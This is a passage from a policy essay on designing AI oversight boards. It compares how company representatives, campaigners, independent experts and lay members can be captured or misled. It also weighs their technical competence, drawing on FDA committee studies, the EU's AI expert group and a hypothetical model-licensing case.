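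The American Academy of Pediatrics sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the changes, partly because the new committee was not fairly balanced. The judge found that at most six of the committee's 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). The government argued that the committee was purely advisory and that Kennedy could change the vaccine schedule without its vote. At a later appeal hearing, one judge could not tell what authority the order relied on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

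The order applied a requirement of balance written by Congress, which is also elected, though supporters of the rival view might see it as an unelected judge overruling the people's choice. If legislators decide which kinds of seat a body should have and officials choose the people, both decisions have a democratic source. If an AI law reserves two seats for consumer organisations, a court can check fairly easily whether an official has filled them correctly. A requirement that a body be "fairly balanced" is much harder to enforce, as judges' disagreements over the phrase since the 1980s show.

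## Which kind of seat is harder for industry or government to influence?

Most influence on a board is harder to see than a minister publicly dismissing a whole committee, as Kennedy did with the US vaccine advisers. Companies can offer members jobs or money, control what they learn about a product, or fill enough seats to outvote them. Officials usually choose the members and run the secretariat, which prepares the meetings. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each route works on four kinds of member.

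| Route | Company representative | Campaigner | Independent expert | Lay member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future jobs | Already works in the industry | Some effect | Strong | Weak |
| Funding | Already paid by the industry | Strong if her group takes company money | Strong | Weak |
| Control of information | Weak | Some effect | Some effect | Strong |
| Outnumbering | Usually benefits from it | Strong | Some effect | Strong |
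| Control of appointments and the secretariat | Weak | Some effect | Strong | Strong |

A company doesn't need to win over its own representative, and the other members know to discount what she says about its costs. Officials may still be able to influence her. If the AI Office is investigating her company, she may hesitate to criticise the Office at a Forum meeting.

### Future jobs

The prospect of a job in industry can influence an expert before any company offers her one. A professor of machine learning knows that the leading labs pay far more than her university does, and that they may be reluctant to hire someone who has just voted to restrict them. This wouldn't appear in her declaration of interest, because nobody has offered her anything yet.

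The EU Panel's rule on contracts with AI providers and SB 1047's ban on financial interests both cover a member's ties while she serves. A law could also bar members from joining a regulated company for, say, two years after they leave. That is reasonable for a full-time commissioner, but it is a heavy restriction on a professor who gave the board a few days a month.

The digital-rights lawyer could also find work in industry, since knowing how a company's critics think is useful in its policy department. But if she softened her position in the hope of a job, her organisation might notice and replace her. The retired head teacher isn't looking for work. An AI lab would have little reason to hire a call-centre agent except for her seat on the board, so an offer would look suspicious.

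### Money and votes on FDA committees

The FDA's advisory committees offer unusually good evidence on experts with industry ties, because members vote on one company's product and report their financial interests. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 drug committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

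The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports that members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for members with financial ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board only for that company. Pham-Kanter found that ties only to that company raised the odds of a favorable vote by about half compared with having no ties (p = 0.03), and that a seat on its advisory board raised the odds fivefold. There was no detectable difference in voting between members with ties to both the company and its competitors and members with no ties.

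Two earlier studies found no statistically significant link between ties and votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), but Pham-Kanter had far more votes to analyse. She still could not show that the money caused the votes. A company may invite scientists onto its advisory board because they already believe in its drug. The cause hardly matters to an official deciding who may sit on a committee, since such a member is likely to favour the company either way.

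A few members with ties to a company can change a small board's decisions. Suppose each of nine members has an independent 52% chance of voting for the company, which needs five votes. The company wins 55% of the time. If one member sits on the company's advisory board and votes for it 84% of the time, the company wins 64% of the time. With three such members, it wins 80% of the time.

Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that committee members with conflicts of interest voted for approval slightly more often than other members under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less often under a broader one. After Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, the committees voted for approval more often, and their average expertise fell sharply. Excluding everyone with a tie therefore doesn't reliably make a committee stricter.

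Pham-Kanter's reassuring result for members with several ties may also not hold for AI. An FDA committee votes on one company's drug, so a member who takes money from several rivals has no obvious favourite. But a rule on frontier models affects all the leading developers, and a researcher with grants from four of them may have more reason to oppose it than a researcher with a grant from one. These ties might do less harm if the board were deciding whether to license a single model.

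Members can't be relied on to judge their own bias. The New York Times describes a survey in which more than 60% of medical residents said gifts could not influence them, but only 16% believed that of other residents. This is a good reason for officials, rather than members, to decide which ties matter. The problem is smaller with lay members, because an eligibility rule can exclude people who take company money without excluding most of the people who could do the job.

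### A third party between regulator and company

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) makes the best-known argument for giving campaigners real power. The argument starts with an inspector and a company that deal with each other for years. They can learn to cooperate, and the company may report a fault early because it trusts the inspector not to punish every mistake. But the same familiarity makes it easier for the inspector to let the company off when she shouldn't. Governments can reduce this danger by limiting inspectors' discretion, moving them between posts or giving one agency several industries to regulate, but each of these measures also makes cooperation harder.

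Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group would have the right to see all the information the regulator sees, join the regulator's negotiations with the company, and take the company to court if the regulator would not.

Suppose an AI developer discovers that its model can help with cyberattacks and asks the regulator for six months to fix it. The official in charge hopes to work for the developer and is inclined to agree. A group that has read the test results can object during the negotiation and sue if the official agrees. If the developer has a 30% chance of winning over the official and a 20% chance of winning over the group, and the two outcomes are independent, it has a 6% chance of winning over both.

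Few civil-society seats come with much access to information or power to enforce rules. Members of the EU's advisory forum, for example, can warn officials, but Article 67 of the AI Act gives them no right to see what developers tell the AI Office and no power to enforce the Act.

The scheme also needs a group that stays independent. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a company might capture the group as well, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place and replace it if it became too friendly with the company. They did not think all capture was harmful. An official who overlooks late paperwork from a company that fixes serious faults quickly may be serving the public well.

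Critics have set stricter conditions. According to the law article *Empowering Stakeholders*, collaborative regulation needs local issues, groups that are willing to cooperate, and mainstream groups that can keep out fringe ones. AI is not a local issue, because developers sell the same models around the world. The groups involved may not be willing to cooperate either, because some campaigners want to stop the work that companies are racing to finish. Excluding fringe groups would also require someone to decide whether a group that wants to halt frontier training counts as fringe.

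*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite underrated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Evidence from drug regulation supports this. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked who represented patients and consumers at 234 voting meetings of FDA drug committees from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the organisation had taken money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.

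Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The section of the FDA's disclosure form that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes, and the FDA may have known about some of them. But their figures are probably too low, because they counted an organisation as free of company money whenever they could not identify its donors.

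Companies also fund campaigners who hold no seat. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a public hearing where many speakers called for a drug's approval. These speakers had accepted money from its maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, for travel and other costs, or represented groups in a coalition that campaigned on the issue.

In the AI developer example, a donation could undo most of the benefit of having a third party. If funding the group gave the developer an 80% chance of winning it over, the developer's chance of winning over both the group and the official would rise from 6% to 24%, not far below the 30% it would have with no group. A law could deny civil-society seats to organisations that receive more than a small share of their income from regulated companies. Groups that depend on government grants would need a similar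 check, because they have reason to be lenient with officials.

### Outnumbered on the EU's first AI expert group

A campaigner with no company funding can still lose if the other side has most of the seats. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018), although the Commission says the call for applications had provided for no more than 30. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists members from Google, IBM, Bosch and BMW, as well as the digital-rights group Access Now and the trade unions' confederation ETUC.

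Some members left, and the Commission replaced most of them. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) lists the final membership.

| Background | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 23 | 46% |
| Academia | 17 | 34% |
| Civil society | 6 | 12% |
| Government bodies | 4 | 8% |

Industry had 23 votes, three short of the 26 needed for a majority, while civil society had six. Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that the group's work went well beyond ethics and that the group needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. His reply explains why the group included several companies, but not why it had nearly four times as many people from industry as from civil society.

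The group's best-known critic was one of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He was an academic in a stakeholder seat, representing the European University Association and its 850 universities, according to Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*. When the group's ethics guidelines came out in April 2019, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He also thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

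Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and that many industry members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they cultivated debates about ethics and paid for academic research on it to delay binding law. Haggstrom, who had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

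This account comes from a member who lost the argument, and others in the group may have had good reasons to prefer softer wording. The loss was also not final, because the guidelines were not binding, and the AI Act later banned several uses, including the social scoring of citizens, which had been on Metzinger's list. But the companies could get the wording they wanted without bribing or misleading anyone, because they had enough seats and the chair came from industry.

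Two ethicists in the group, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, also criticized the Commission. In 2020, after it published a white paper on AI, they wrote that it had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. An advisory group can lend its name to a policy it did not shape, whether its members are stakeholders, experts or lay people.

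Being outnumbered weakens experts less than campaigners, because the other groups often need experts' votes. It weakens lay members more, since they seldom arrive with allies. Even a company representative can be outnumbered, for example if she represents a start-up among employees of much larger firms. The simplest protection is to set the number of seats for each group in law, which Article 67 does not do.

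### Who chooses the members and runs the meetings

In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's expert groups. By 2015 there were 830 groups, with 25,000 members. Many respondents to the consultation complained that corporate interests had too many seats. In a 2016 recommendation, the Ombudsman focused on what outsiders could not check. Nobody could tell whether a group was balanced, because the Commission had never formally defined "balance".

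The recommendation also covered experts whom officials wrongly class as independent. Such a member upsets the balance of the group, and her colleagues may think her views are neutral when they are close to an interested party's. They are less likely to make that mistake with a known lobbyist.

During the inquiry, the Commission agreed to hold public calls for applications, standardise declarations of interest and require organisations to join the Transparency Register. These promises led to the 2016 rules that now govern expert groups. But when the Ombudsman asked that members update their declarations every year, the Commission preferred to rely on members to report any change.

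The European Ombudsman returned to the subject in 2025. Its *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups* welcomed the Commission's training and network of coordinators, but found that officials had no deadlines for publishing documents and no duty to tell the public which ones they had withheld. The minutes of one business advisory group left out individual members' positions, so outsiders who know who holds the seats still cannot tell whose views prevailed.

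The Commission influences these groups' work as well as choosing their members. In its reply to the inquiry, it said that it "steers their work" and may invite only some types of members to a meeting, depending on the agenda. Under its internal guidelines, officials should write a group's mandate without negotiating it with the members. They should also not accept legislation that creates expert groups, because creating them should be the Commission's prerogative. The AI Act still created the Forum and the Panel, which gives their members some protection because the Commission can't abolish either body or rewrite the Act's membership rules by itself.

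In the United States, officials have used their control over appointments to avoid checking members' interests. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) examined nine departments and agencies. Three, the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior, had appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when they wanted members to use their own judgement on the government's behalf. Representatives did not undergo conflict-of-interest review, so a scientist with shares in an affected company could give supposedly neutral advice without being checked.

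The government's response had limited effect. In 2004 and 2005 the Office of Government Ethics told agencies not to class people as representatives solely because of their expertise, and a public database began to list each member's category. Nazzaro (2008) told Congress in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* that the practice had continued at the three departments through 2007. One agency had recorded some members as representing the committee they sat on. Across the government, representatives' share of committee members fell only from just over 17% in 2005 to about 16% in 2007. The agency in charge of advisory committees could suggest changes but not order them.

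As Nazzaro explained, even a correctly labeled special government employee may take part in a matter that affects her outside employer, as long as it affects the employer only as one of a class and she has no personal stake such as shares. An AI lab's employee who owned no shares might therefore be able to hold the title of independent expert and advise on a rule for all developers.

Organisations have some defence against officials who control a committee. If the secretariat keeps an item off the agenda, a company can lobby legislators and a campaign group can go to the press, much as ECNL and its allies did when they published their letter about the delayed Forum. An expert can publish her objections too, but she may need the same officials to reappoint her. A lay member usually has no platform or colleagues outside the board.

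### Lay members on their own

American states have decades of experience with lay members, usually called public members, on the boards that license professions. These boards often show the risk of relying on a single outsider. North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, a dental hygienist and one consumer member when it tried to stop non-dentists, who often charged less, from selling teeth whitening. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the board, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the profession could not claim the state's immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervised it.

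The consumer member had one vote in eight and could not have stopped the dentists. The case doesn't show how public members generally vote, or what a larger group of them could do. Their effect is hard to measure because a state that adds public members to a board often changes other rules at the same time, and either change could explain stricter discipline afterwards.

Lay members would depend on staff even if they had more seats. Suppose a developer submits a 400-page safety report on Monday and the board votes on Friday. A company representative can ask colleagues who write such reports. A digital-rights lawyer can give it to a researcher at her organisation, if confidentiality rules allow, and a professor can read the technical chapters herself. A lay member, such as a head teacher, will probably rely on a ten-page summary from the secretariat. If the official who wrote the summary left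 out a failed test, the lay member won't know to ask about it.

Companies can use the same weakness. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) warns that policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data gives sophisticated interest groups an opening. If the secretariat bases its summary on the developer's own figures, the developer can influence a lay member it has never met. Even if she is honest and has no conflicts of interest to declare, she may still vote as the company hoped.

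A law could give lay members the full documents, the right to call outside witnesses and a small budget for an analyst who answers to them rather than the secretariat. The analyst would need the same conflict checks as an expert member, since several lay votes might depend on one person's reading of the evidence. Lay members would then be harder to mislead, but they would still have no organisation to defend them if a governor decided to dismiss them.

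Lay members are the hardest for industry to influence with jobs and money, but the easiest to influence for whoever controls the board's information and appointments. Campaigners are harder than lay members for officials to influence, and can expose a company's influence over those officials, provided the campaigners' own funding doesn't compromise them and they have enough votes to matter. Experts protect a board against false technical claims, but can be influenced through their grants and careers. A company's seat offers no protection against its own industry, although the company can afford to challenge officials and rivals.

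## What does each kind of seat cost in technical competence?

Even a member nobody has bought or misled can vote badly because she doesn't understand the evidence. Only some of the board's work is technical, so how often that would happen depends on the task. The table divides the work into five tasks. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon. A safety case is a company's written argument that its model is safe enough.

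| Task | Specialist knowledge | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a capability test is sound | A great deal | How much doubt to tolerate |
| Setting a threshold | A great deal, to say what the number predicts | Whether to risk missing a dangerous model or burdening a safe one |
| Reading a safety case | A great deal | How much evidence is enough |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Enough to understand the estimate | Nearly all of it |
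| Deciding who should bear the risk | Enough to identify who is exposed | Nearly all of it |

### A licence for a model that might help an attacker

Suppose a company asks a licensing agency for permission to release a model. Its testers tried 300 times to get past the model's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon, and every attempt failed. In its safety case, the company estimates a 1 in 200 chance per year that the model enables a serious attack. Such an attack would kill about 1,000 people, so the expected loss is five lives a year. The company also expects the model to save ten lives a year by speeding up drug research.

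A specialist would probably start with the 300 failures. Even if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through. The specialist would also ask whether the testers were as skilled as a determined attacker. The retired head teacher could follow this reasoning if someone explained it, but she would be unlikely to think of it herself.

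Suppose the specialists conclude that the yearly chance of an attack is somewhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50. The expected loss is then between half a life and 20 lives a year. That loss is half the number of lives the model saves at the company's figure, but twice that number at 1 in 50. The evidence can't settle which figure the agency should act on, because that depends on how cautious people want to be when the experts don't know.

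Even if everyone accepted the 1 in 200 figure, some people would refuse any chance of killing 1,000 people at once in return for a small, steady benefit. The people at risk and the people who benefit also only partly overlap. Residents of a large city might be more likely to be attacked, while the patients who need the new drugs live everywhere and the company's shareholders take the profit. A professor of machine learning has no more authority on these questions than the head teacher.

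Specialists cannot estimate risk without relying on value judgements, because someone must first decide which attacks to test for and what counts as serious. If "serious" means mass death, nobody will test whether the model helps men track down former partners who have fled from them. Lay members who see only the final estimate would have no say in those decisions.

### Discussing a science without being able to do it

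Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, offer a useful scale for how much of a technical field an outsider has learned. Someone with no expertise can't hold a worthwhile conversation with specialists, someone with interactional expertise can discuss the field well with them, and someone with contributory expertise can add to the science itself. Collins and Evans based the scale on their own experience as sociologists who study scientists. Such sociologists rarely reach the contributory level, and some have failed to learn a field well enough even to analyse it.

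A board member needs interactional expertise to question a safety case, and that expertise can take a long time to acquire. Collins drew on more than three decades of engagement when he explained the idea in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. Interactional expertise also has limits. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recalls that Collins tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which led to a heated argument with the physicists. The article calls the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

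A board member doesn't need to know a whole field. One lay member of an English medical committee needed about nine months to understand how the committee worked, which may be a better guide to the time required. After nine months on an AI board, a lay member could be judging models and tests that didn't exist when she joined, but she would still know to ask how many attempts the testers made, who paid them and what they left out.

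The head teacher could also be useful at her first meeting by using what Collins and Evans call "discrimination", which means judging a claim by its source and consistency rather than its science. People can ask whether the speaker has been wrong before, or whether the claim is suspiciously self-serving. If a company describes its model as poor at chemistry in its safety case but promises faster drug discovery in its advertisements, she can ask which is true. This won't catch a mistake in a consistent report from an honest company.

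The digital-rights lawyer starts further ahead, though she may have interactional expertise in how companies use personal data and almost none in biological weapons.

Some people without credentials know things scientists don't. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster landed on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local sheep farmers, who knew how their sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the hills. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists'. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a data labeller's experience of grading a model's answers.

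This is a better argument for seating particular workers than for seating the public. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because such knowledge belongs to small groups with special experience. They also treat scientists as ordinary citizens outside their own specialism. In *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification*, a voting member of a German committee that reviews both human and veterinary medicines makes the same point about drugs for snakes and fish: "I have no idea what to vote for." The two AI academics on California's Board might have been in much the same position when the guidance turned to nerve agents.

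### What outsiders did on medical committees

The best evidence on outsiders in technical meetings comes from medicine. In *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* (2022), Biggane, Young and colleagues studied committees that write clinical guidelines for NICE, which advises England's health service. One researcher spent about 230 hours at 22 meetings and training sessions, and interviewed 18 people. NICE's "lay members" are patients, carers and charity staff, so some of them would hold stakeholder seats under an AI law.

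The researchers focused on how committees chose the health outcomes that would determine which evidence they reviewed. Lay members rarely took part, and the researchers found only four cases where they influenced the choice. In one, the doctors on a cancer committee disagreed about whether to consider how patients could manage their own condition. The chair asked a patient on the committee, who had been mostly silent, for his view. He spoke in favour, and the committee included the subject.

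In another case, a health professional remarked that lay members wouldn't know or care about outcomes that do not heal with time. The chair then asked a carer for her view. She suggested an outcome in everyday words, and a professional translated it into a clinical term.

The exception was a senior employee of a patient charity, who suggested outcomes without needing to be invited. She said that if she had been an ordinary member of the public, she would have had no idea how to make sense of the material. Other charity staff also coped with the technical content, although some found the process confusing. A civil-society seat may therefore reduce a board's technical competence much less than a lay seat does. But a lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain all the silence, because many health professionals also said little in the early meetings.

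*Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review* (Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues, 2002) examined 2,190 proposals for breast cancer research that 638 scientists and 85 "consumers", breast cancer survivors with experience of advocacy, had scored for the US Department of Defense. For 76.2% of the proposals, the final score would have been the same without the consumers' votes. Their votes made the score more favourable for 15.2% and less favourable for 8.6%, and all but 13 of these changes were only 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

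The consumers made up only about 12% of the reviewers, which may explain why their influence looks so small. On such a panel, even if every consumer scored a proposal a full point away from the scientists, the average would move by only about 0.12. Scientists often don't change much through discussion either. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the line between funding and rejection.

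*Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a trial by a national health research funder in which outsiders had more effect. The second phase involved patients and other stakeholders, and only 13 of the 25 best-scoring proposals after it had been in the top 25 after the first phase. The patients and stakeholders seemed to score more critically than the scientists. But the trial had no comparison group, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the change in ranking.

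Members can also vote alike because some defer to others. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 866 votes on 89 drugs and devices and found no difference in voting patterns among members with clinical, scientific and consumer perspectives. Committee members described pressure to conform, and they were unanimous on 66% of the drugs they recommended, though the consumer members may simply have agreed with the doctors.

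Community members of US ethics boards were most active on subjects they could judge for themselves. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 board meetings. Community members rarely led the review of a study and were hesitant to do so. They took a much larger part in open discussion, paid particular attention to what researchers told participants, and raised confidentiality more often than other reviewers did. Lidz and colleagues thought community members contributed a non-scientific view of the research more than they represented the community.

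Many lay members deferred when the discussion was technical. Coulman, Nicholson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and optimising patient and public involvement in trial oversight*, observed 14 meetings about eight British clinical trials that had run into difficulties. Members of the public attended six of the meetings and were largely passive at three, where nobody encouraged them to speak. One committee chair said that they "ratified our decisions". Hashem, Calnan and Brown (2017), in *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals*, report that a committee member at a drug appraisal asked a patient whether a description of how the disease progressed was reasonable, and she replied that she couldn't comment.

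Several features of these committees do not carry over to AI. Patients know what it is like to have the disease, and someone rejected by hiring software might bring similar knowledge to a board that oversees it, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of a model that helps to make weapons. Medicine also has long-established methods for testing treatments, so what a lay member learns stays useful for longer than it would in AI. The evidence from the committees is limited too, because the researchers recorded what people said and how they voted, which can't show whether outsiders improved the committees' decisions.

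### What expert seats leave out

The people who know most about a new frontier model usually work for the company that built it. A professor can study the released version, but she probably hasn't seen its training data or the tests the company abandoned. Strict conflict-of-interest rules keep the company's engineers off a board, and often the outside testers it pays too.

Drug regulation has the same problem. BioPharma Dive reports that the industry group PhRMA told the FDA there was a shortage of available or eligible experts in areas such as rare diseases and emerging technologies. PhRMA has its own reasons for wanting looser rules, but some current and former committee members agree, as the headline of Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* indicates. Cooper and Riskind found that expertise fell sharply after Congress tightened the rules, which suggests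 that stricter rules do reduce technical competence.

A board can recover some of this knowledge by questioning a company's engineers as witnesses without giving them a vote. It still needs at least one independent member or adviser who can tell when an engineer's answer is incomplete.

Independent experts may also share assumptions. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) analysed 49 meetings at which panels voted on new devices. For members who were neither doctors nor statisticians, such as engineers and ethicists, the odds of voting against approval rather than for it were about 2.4 times those for doctors. These members also spoke about 200 fewer words per meeting. They were experts too, so this isn't evidence about lay members, and nobody knows whether their votes were right. But it suggests that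 a panel from one profession can agree too easily.

Expertise also helps only if members act on it. Zuckerman found many examples of FDA committee members who strongly criticised a product or its studies and then voted to approve it. Nine machine-learning researchers could likewise spot every flaw in a safety case and still approve it because they were used to such flaws.

Lay members may bring different attitudes to risk as well as different questions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* cites a study in which healthy people rated the risks of typical research higher than US federal rules would. The participants may have misunderstood the risks, or the rules may tolerate more risk than the public would. Specialists can help a board check the first explanation but not the second.

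### Evidence that members may not see

A member's technical ability doesn't help if she can't see the evidence. In the licensing case, the company might withhold the 300 prompts because they would show attackers what to try, or because another developer could train its model to pass the same test. Without seeing the prompts, even an expert in biological weapons can't judge whether the testers asked for the right things.

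Secrecy limits some seats more than others. An OpenAI employee could hardly be allowed to read a rival's training methods, so a company representative may have to leave the room when her knowledge would be most useful. The head teacher is a safer reader because she has no product to improve. With the digital-rights lawyer, the company might fear that her organisation would use the material in a lawsuit. If she promises confidentiality, she can't show the material to her organisation's researcher, and the board loses some of the expertise that came with her seat. The board also loses some expertise, though less, when a professor can't consult colleagues.

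Security clearance also divides members. Outsiders can get it, as some have on the US Energy Department's ethics boards, but vetting could exclude a leading researcher because of her foreign citizenship. If only three of nine members have clearance, the other six must either trust those three or vote without knowing why their cleared colleagues are worried about the model. The EU's Panel is divided in a milder way, since only the members assigned to a task see a company's answers.

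A board could require security clearance for every member who will vote on classified tests, and delay the vote until enough members are cleared. For trade secrets, members could read the full documents in a secure room, with an adviser who has read them too. Neither measure would help if the company never gave the regulator the results, so the board also needs a legal right to obtain them.

### Training, staff and outside tests

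Lay members often ask for more training. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* reports this for US ethics boards. A short course may not be enough. NICE told its lay members at a training day that it needed their views on health outcomes. They called the training helpful, but none of those Biggane and colleagues interviewed said it had influenced their part in choosing outcomes.

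More intensive courses look more promising. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a committee of community members at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who took a demanding course in peer review. They then reassessed proposals that experts had already reviewed, and nine projects that the usual method would not have chosen received funding. The committee had its own stage in the process, so the course may not fully explain this result. Campaign groups can also train people. NBCCF's *Breast Cancer Advocate Involvement in the Research Process* describes an intensive course that teaches breast cancer advocates the basic language and concepts of the science.

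An AI board could teach its members to read capability tests and update the course whenever testing methods changed. Frequent meetings would also help. In *Collaborating with consumer and community representatives in health and medical research*, an Australian representative said that having three months between meetings made it hard to remember what people had explained. But if training taught lay members to share the engineers' assumptions, the board would lose the outside view it wanted. Biggane and colleagues therefore warn against relying on training alone and recommend teaching the professionals to use plain language.

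Seating more than one outsider also makes it easier for each to speak. In *Enablers to successful patient and public involvement in Palliative Care Research*, a person who had been the only member of the public on several Australian health committees described becoming reluctant to speak up. Others in the study gained confidence from hearing each other.

Independent staff can supply knowledge that members don't have time to acquire. Collins and Evans suggest that when specialists won't learn to talk with another group, that group should have a representative who understands the science. A Greenpeace scientist, for example, might have helped the Cumbrian farmers. On an AI board, an analyst could fill this role for lay members. In the licensing case, she might point out that a risk of 1 in 200 a year adds up to about 5% over ten years, which may strike members differently.

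When board members doubt the evidence itself, commissioning tests may help more than adding another expert seat. The board could pay an independent laboratory to repeat the company's test with 3,000 attempts. If they all failed, the board could be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind was below about 0.1%, compared with about 1% after 300 failures. Every member would have better evidence, but the laboratory would need access to the model, and the results might arrive after the company wanted to release it.

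These remedies work better if lay members and campaigners can use them before the board chooses its tests. At NICE, committee members sometimes asked for new evidence once they understood the subject, but the staff lacked the time and people to search again, and the committee usually had to keep to the terms it had set in its first meetings. On an AI board, someone who wanted to know whether the model helps stalkers would have to ask while the testers were still deciding what to look for.
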